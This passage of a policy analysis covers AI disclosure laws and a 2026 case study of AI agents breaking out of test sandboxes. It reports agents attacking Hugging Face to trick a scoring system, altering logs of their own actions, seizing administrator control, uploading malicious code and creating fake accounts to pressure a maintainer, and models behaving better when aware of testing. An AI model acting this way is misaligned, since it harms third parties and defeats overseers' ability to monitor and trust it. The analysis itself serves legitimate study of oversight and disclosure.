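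*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compares the three state laws and defends their general approach. Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, because it holds developers to their own safety commitments.

*Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives a similar justification for SB 53. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check what they say. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor had commissioned. Singer and colleagues describe the law as a first step and want California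 to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents. Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives the incident reports, so they know the subject well, but some have a stake in it.

This approach combines trusting developers with checking their claims, but the checking is much less developed. California can fine a developer for a false statement, but SB 53 gives the state no routine way to discover one. The attorney general would probably have to rely on an insider, an outside evaluator or an investigation after something had gone wrong. Illinois's audits address this weakness and may be more useful than its higher fines.

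### Proposals in Congress

There is no equivalent federal law. In mid-2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the draft would require published safety frameworks and independent verification, but not government approval before release. Trahan and others have since made further proposals, some of them stricter. None of these had become law by early December 2026, so the state laws remain the main American rules on what developers say about catastrophic risk.

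### Whether liability makes companies say less

The main objection to these laws is that they may discourage companies from speaking. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the law's ban on misleading statements gives AI companies a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk at all.

This has happened before under California's Unfair Competition Law. In the late 1990s an activist named Marc Kasky sued Nike over press releases and letters in which it had defended conditions in its suppliers' factories. In 2002 the state's supreme court ruled that the statements could count as commercial speech, which made Nike easier to sue if they were false. Nike then withheld its next report on corporate responsibility. It settled in 2003 by paying $1.5 million to a labour rights group, and did not publish another report until 2005. (California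 voters have since restricted such suits to people who have lost money or property.)

SB 53's fines seem too small to frighten companies in the same way. If lawyers thought a frank paragraph about a model's weaknesses had a 5% chance of leading to the maximum fine, the expected cost would be $50,000. The low cap makes the law weak against deliberate lies, but also less of a threat to honest companies. However, lawyers would also worry about the cost of an investigation, and about customers using the paragraph as evidence in their own lawsuits.

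The duty to follow a published framework may do more to discourage candour. It gives companies a new reason to write vague frameworks, because a promise to halt a release if the model gives usable help in 25% of attempts is much easier to break than a promise to "consider appropriate measures". SB 53 doesn't require frameworks to include any numbers.

*Catastrophic Liability* argues the opposite, that thorough records reduce a responsible developer's legal risk. American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, even if the whole industry did less. In a 1932 case, a court held that a tugboat should have carried a working radio receiver, although most tugboats had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo. *Catastrophic Liability* also cites research in which judges, lawyers and insurers agreed that good records can greatly reduce a nuclear operator's exposure to lawsuits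 and help it get insurance. The argument is persuasive for a careful company, but a company that ignored its own testers' warnings would be worse off with good records and may prefer not to keep them.

### Evidence from securities law

Listed companies have been sued over their public statements for decades, and studies of them suggest that liability can increase or reduce how much they disclose.

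Skinner (1994), in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News*, found that American companies disclosed very bad quarterly results early about 25% of the time, but other results less than 10% of the time. A likely reason is that investors sue when a share price suddenly collapses, and an early warning makes it harder to claim that managers hid the problem. Houston, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, studied changes in the law that affected the risk of lawsuits, and found that companies issued more earnings forecasts when the risk rose and fewer when it fell.

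Other studies suggest instead that the risk of being sued discourages companies from disclosing information. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, studied companies involved in 827 lawsuits over their disclosures. The companies provided less information after being sued, perhaps because they had learned that any statement could be used against them. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) found that high-technology companies issued more forecasts after a 1995 law gave forecasts legal protection, and that those at greater risk of being sued increased theirs most.

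These results conflict less than they seem to. Bad news about a listed company eventually reaches its share price, and investors can then sue the company for withholding it, so fear of a lawsuit can make managers disclose it. There is no similar signal when an AI developer withholds information about a dangerous ability. Under SB 53, silence is the developer's safest choice for anything it isn't required to disclose. Liability for false statements is therefore more likely to reduce voluntary disclosure in AI than in finance, unless the law also requires companies to speak.

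### How a law can punish lies without rewarding silence

The most direct remedy is to require specific facts. SB 53 requires "summaries" of risk assessments and their results, which allows phrases such as "limited ability to assist attackers". A rule could instead require developers to publish the number of attempts and successes in each test that the framework calls for. A developer could then neither omit the results nor describe them vaguely, and being precise would add little risk because every other developer would have to publish the same kinds of figures.

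Safe harbours protect a company from punishment if it meets certain conditions, which can reduce the fear of making honest mistakes. SB 53's good-faith exception is a safe harbour, but a company learns whether its statement was "reasonable" only after the attorney general has sued. A clearer rule might excuse any inadvertent error that the company corrects publicly within ten days of discovering it, much as American aviation protects pilots who promptly report their own inadvertent mistakes.

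Confidential reports allow a developer to tell a regulator what it would not tell the public. California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from its public records law, so a company can describe a weakness without informing attackers or journalists. The public, however, has to trust the regulator to read the reports and act on them. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Because there are so few large developers, the office may have to leave out most of the useful detail to avoid identifying them.

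A company could also use confidentiality to mislead, by telling the regulator about a serious weakness while telling the public that all is well. SB 53's ban covers the public statement, and the confidential report would be strong evidence that the company knew the statement was false. A regulator that receives such reports should routinely compare them with what the company publishes.

### The free-speech challenge

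In the United States, a company can argue that a law forcing it to publish something violates the First Amendment, which protects the right not to speak as well as the right to speak. Courts are more lenient toward laws that require commercial disclosures. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a government may require a business to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in its advertising if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Requirements for food labels and warnings on medicines easily pass this test.

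Two 2024 decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, are less encouraging for SB 53. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court found that the state had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it objected to a law that made online businesses report how their services might harm children, because it thought the law forced companies to give opinions on a disputed subject.

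A developer could make the same argument about catastrophic risk. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause a disaster, and a company that considers the idea far-fetched might object to having to publish assessments of it. The state could answer that SB 53 concerns the safety of the company's own product and lets the company reach its own conclusions. It could also point to securities law, which has for decades required companies to describe the risks of their business.

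SB 53's ban on misleading statements is easier to defend in court when a company is selling something, because the First Amendment does not protect false advertising. But the ban would also cover statements outside advertising, such as a chief executive's newspaper article about whether AI might escape human control, and courts protect political argument much more strongly than advertising.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and told the Justice Department to set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court. If a court struck down the narrative parts of SB 53, a requirement to report test counts could still survive, because a count such as "18 of 60 attempts" is a fact about a test rather than an opinion about the future.

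## What AI companies said about their models' break-ins in 2026

The new laws on AI disclosure had their first serious test in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task with little human direction.) Anthropic, Meta and Google then acknowledged that their own models had also entered outside systems during tests. The four competitors had similar incidents to report within about two months, so readers can compare their public statements.

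### What OpenAI knew before the break-in

OpenAI had told the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes, according to the complaint that California later filed. A sandbox is a closed environment meant to stop a model from reaching outside computers. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, gives the dates of what its staff noticed:

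| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, responders find that someone has taken administrator control of an internal system, and they shut it down |
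| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack has affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare findings and see that they are probably investigating the same incident |
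| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

When Hugging Face announced the attack, it did not know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI admitted its role within about a day of finding the connection. OpenAI deserves some credit for that, but Hugging Face had already found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so it would probably have identified OpenAI before long.

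In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This is literally true, since OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alert of 19 July. But that was three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to connect the two. The statement credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack on its own systems. It omitted the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, so a reader could easily assume that OpenAI had received no earlier warning.

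The omission may have been innocent. OpenAI called its findings preliminary, and later explained that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages in early July. If so, the news was lost inside OpenAI, as the finding about cyberattacks was lost inside the imaginary company. However, when OpenAI updated the statement on 28 July, it still did not mention the alerts. Its staff described some of the earlier activity at a security conference on 5 August. In its August report, OpenAI listed the alerts with dates and conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, treated these missed warnings as the report's main news.

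OpenAI also said in its 28 July update that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. Its August report said that agents running on a different model, from the same family as its next product, Astra, had regained administrator control of an internal system on 19 July. The two statements are consistent, because that model attacked OpenAI's systems and not Hugging Face's, and OpenAI did not intend to release that version. But a customer who had read only the July update would have been more reassured about Astra than OpenAI's records justified.

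### What the outside reviewers added

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine its agents' behaviour, and gave them about 1,300 records of the agents' work, including unedited reasoning. The reviewers' 91-page report appeared on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page one. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack, but not the alert of 27 June, the discovery of 5 July or OpenAI's response after 19 July. The reviewers were therefore much better able to check what the agents did than how OpenAI's staff handled the warnings.

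METR and Redwood corrected an important part of OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI had said in July that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test, and its August report still described them as looking for solutions. METR and Redwood found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so they could trick it into accepting answers they had not obtained honestly. The agents also altered records of their own actions. An agent that hides its cheating is more worrying than one that looks up an answer, because its developer can't rely on the records it leaves.

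Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report quoted almost none of the models' reasoning and included none of its employees' reasoning. The missing employee reasoning matters more for judging the company, because OpenAI disclosed that on-call staff advised letting the June test continue but did not explain why. Forlini noticed that OpenAI had also left out the exact instructions it gave the agents, and received no answer when she asked about them.

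OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings. CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers, whose job is to protect the company, so its involvement gives the public less reassurance than a review that the reviewers publish themselves.

In July, OpenAI also left open whether the model behind the attack had reached "Critical", the highest danger level in its Preparedness Framework. The framework calls for a halt to development of a model at that level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. Platformer reported in *A big week for AI denialism* that it had asked OpenAI whether the model qualified and got no reply. OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the model by 25 July, and said on 28 July that its safety committees would consider the incident under the framework once its review was complete. But outsiders learn little from a threshold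 if the company won't say whether a model that has broken into another company has crossed it.

### How the number of incidents grew

On 28 July OpenAI wrote that it was finding "a small number of cases" in which its models had used other people's exposed passwords or access keys on outside services. It listed four accounts from the Hugging Face incident and mentioned a few others. On 16 September it disclosed six more incidents and began a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). It also disclosed incidents that two outside testing partners had found in their own tests of its models (OpenAI).

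By late September OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). It published anonymised summaries of what its agents had done, which ranged from getting past access controls to posting unwanted material on websites. On 25 September it added that agents had sent training and evaluation data to outside services, and it removed users' images from hosting sites. A month earlier, it had reported that the Hugging Face incident had no impact on customer data, which a reader could easily have taken as an assurance about all the incidents.

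A rising count does not prove that the earlier statements were dishonest. OpenAI had said in July that its review was continuing, and it later searched millions of past runs with improved methods. It also changed what it was looking for. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem, and later as a case of misalignment, in which models pursue a task in ways their developers did not intend. A search for misalignment would include cases that a search for security breaches would miss, such as an agent filling a website with unwanted posts.

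### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic made its first disclosure on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's. By 9 September it had reported four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

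Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) concluded that the models had behaved badly, although the company could have blamed the configuration mistake alone. It said the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Anthropic was assessing its own models, and the assessment covered only those four cases.

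A fifth case was worse. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that no harm had resulted. When it replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over to real use. In its own assessment that month, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

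The institute has no product to sell, so its account is easier to trust than a developer's. But it had run the test itself, with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off, so it was also reporting on its own mistake. An outside tester can have an incentive to blame the model rather than the test, and a developer can have the opposite incentive.

Meta and Google confirmed similar events. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. The four developers' earlier assurances are harder to compare than their disclosures. The safety frameworks that SB 53 requires cover internal use, but general policies seldom include details of how a developer will isolate a particular test from the internet.

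| Incident | First public account | Fuller accounts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July | Hugging Face, OpenAI, and METR with Redwood |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Anthropic, from 30 July | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 in the British test | UK AI Security Institute | The institute and Anthropic |
| Meta's incident | Meta, by August | Press reports |
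| Google's incidents | Google, by September | Press reports |

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. The claims below are the state's allegations, and no court had tested them by early December.

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public with several assurances:

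- that it kept experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight;
- that it monitored its models robustly;
- that its sandboxes were secure enough to stop models from breaking out and causing damage.

California alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. The state also alleges that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

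California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), or 28, according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026), roughly a third of the total in either case. If the figures are right and count the same kind of event, this is selective disclosure on a large scale. But one published summary might cover several incidents, and OpenAI might have confirmed some of the 80 only shortly before it told the state.

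Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. The office alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and that it handed over public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages sent to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation that OpenAI repeatedly obstructed the state's investigations.

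In response to California's lawsuit, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the behaviour. He added that the lawsuit seemed to single OpenAI out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" had identified (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release (Mills, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, 2026).

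Pusateri was right that the problem is common. Three competitors had reported break-ins, and according to Johnson, METR told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. This may weaken the claim that OpenAI was unusually careless, but it does much less to weaken the claim that it misled people, because a company that promises constant oversight has to provide it even if its competitors do not.

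OpenAI's August report may be some of the best evidence for the state, since it shows that staff saw warning signs and let a test continue. It also gives OpenAI a defence on one point. The complaint says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it, whereas the report says an internal alert on 19 July started the investigation. OpenAI might also argue that "robust" monitoring is puffery, though a claim of "constant oversight", if the company used such words, would be easier to disprove.

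The state sued under the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which covers harm to a whole community. It wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far larger if the court counted each misleading communication, as the judge did in the Johnson & Johnson case. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices under court order, which could cost the company more than the penalties.

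The case had barely begun by early December, because a defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint.

### Why California's reporting rule missed the attack

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a reportable incident. The agents hurt nobody, so the rule on loss of control did not apply. The closest fit was the rule on models that deceive their developers, but tricking a test's scoring system would be hard to connect to a disaster on the scale the law describes.

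Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had first proposed a broader bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. After the attack, Wiener said Newsom should have accepted it.

OpenAI had once opposed SB 53, but on 21 August, according to Constantin, it became the first major AI developer to ask for changes to the law. It wanted California to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and testing as well as after release. It defined such incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development, and both requirements would apply to its competitors too.

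The proposed definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it has two large gaps. It would exclude an agent knocking a website offline without reaching any confidential information. It would also exclude an agent taking control of its developer's own systems, as OpenAI's agents had done by 5 July, even though such incidents can be useful warnings of an attack on somebody else.

The deadline also matters. If the law had required OpenAI to report what its responders found on 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July under SB 53's 15-day limit, when agents were already inside Hugging Face. Under the 72-hour limit that New York has adopted, it would have been due on 30 June. Writing the report might have brought the problem to senior leaders while they could still have stopped the tests.

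### The European Commission's inquiries

By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly within the month.

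The European Commission can fine companies for misleading answers, so they may answer its questions more carefully than a journalist's. But some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, European law has a gap much like California's, because its rules don't apply to dangerous models that are still in the laboratory.

The reported investigations concern two companies that disclosed a good deal about their incidents. The Commission may have good reasons for choosing them, and disclosure should not protect a company from investigation, but other developers may conclude that it is safer to publish less. No AI developer has the protection American pilots get for reporting their own inadvertent mistakes.

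### How each fact came out

No single mechanism would have given the public the whole story:

| What the public learned | What brought it to light |
|---|---|
| Somebody's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face | The victim |
| The agents were OpenAI's | The company, after comparing findings with the victim |
| OpenAI had received alerts in June and early July | The company's technical report |
| The agents wanted to trick the scoring system | Outside reviewers with access to OpenAI's records |
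| Employees had reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring | Insiders, through the press |
| OpenAI had allegedly lost control of agents more than 80 times | The state's investigation |
| Claude Mythos 5 had created fake accounts | A government tester |
| Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google had also broken out | The companies |

OpenAI disclosed many of the details of its own failures, including the embarrassing dates. But it published its first account only after the victim had gone public, and the largest number emerged from a legal investigation. The insiders' warnings, which Democratic members of Congress cited in October, concern what executives knew. Neither the victim nor reviewers limited to one week of records could easily have discovered that.

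It was partly luck that the victim could detect and investigate the attack. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security team, and it reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. A school or a small business might never have noticed the intruder, or might have blamed an ordinary criminal.

### Why the company with the longest list may not be the least honest

It would be easy to rank the four developers by the number of incidents they have reported, but the ranking would mean little. The number that a company publishes depends on three things:

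incidents published = incidents that happened × share the company finds × share it discloses.

Suppose two companies each have 100 incidents. The first searches its records thoroughly, finds 80 and publishes 27. The second hardly looks, finds 10 and publishes all 10. The public learns about fewer of the second company's incidents, even though that company disclosed every one it found. If Cooper and colleagues are right that honesty includes seeking the truth, the second company deserves little credit for its full disclosure.

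The companies probably also ran different numbers of risky tests. For example, 80 incidents in 4 million runs would be half the rate of 4 incidents in 100,000 runs. Without knowing how many runs each company searched, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's models escaped more often than Anthropic's or whether OpenAI ran more tests and looked harder.

The companies also faced different outside pressure. OpenAI faced a victim that had already gone public, questions from Congress and a subpoena, any of which could reveal facts that a company under less scrutiny could keep to itself. Anthropic, Meta and Google made their disclosures after OpenAI had taken the worst of the publicity. Silence would have been riskier by then, because reporters and officials had reason to ask every developer whether its models had done the same. Their disclosures may therefore reflect OpenAI's example as much as their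 own candour.

Comparing one company's statements over time avoids most of these problems. OpenAI's July statements left out alerts that its staff had already investigated, and differences in search methods between companies cannot explain that omission. To compare the companies, the same outside team would need to search a random sample of each developer's test records, using the same definition of an incident, and publish how many incidents it found and how many runs it searched.
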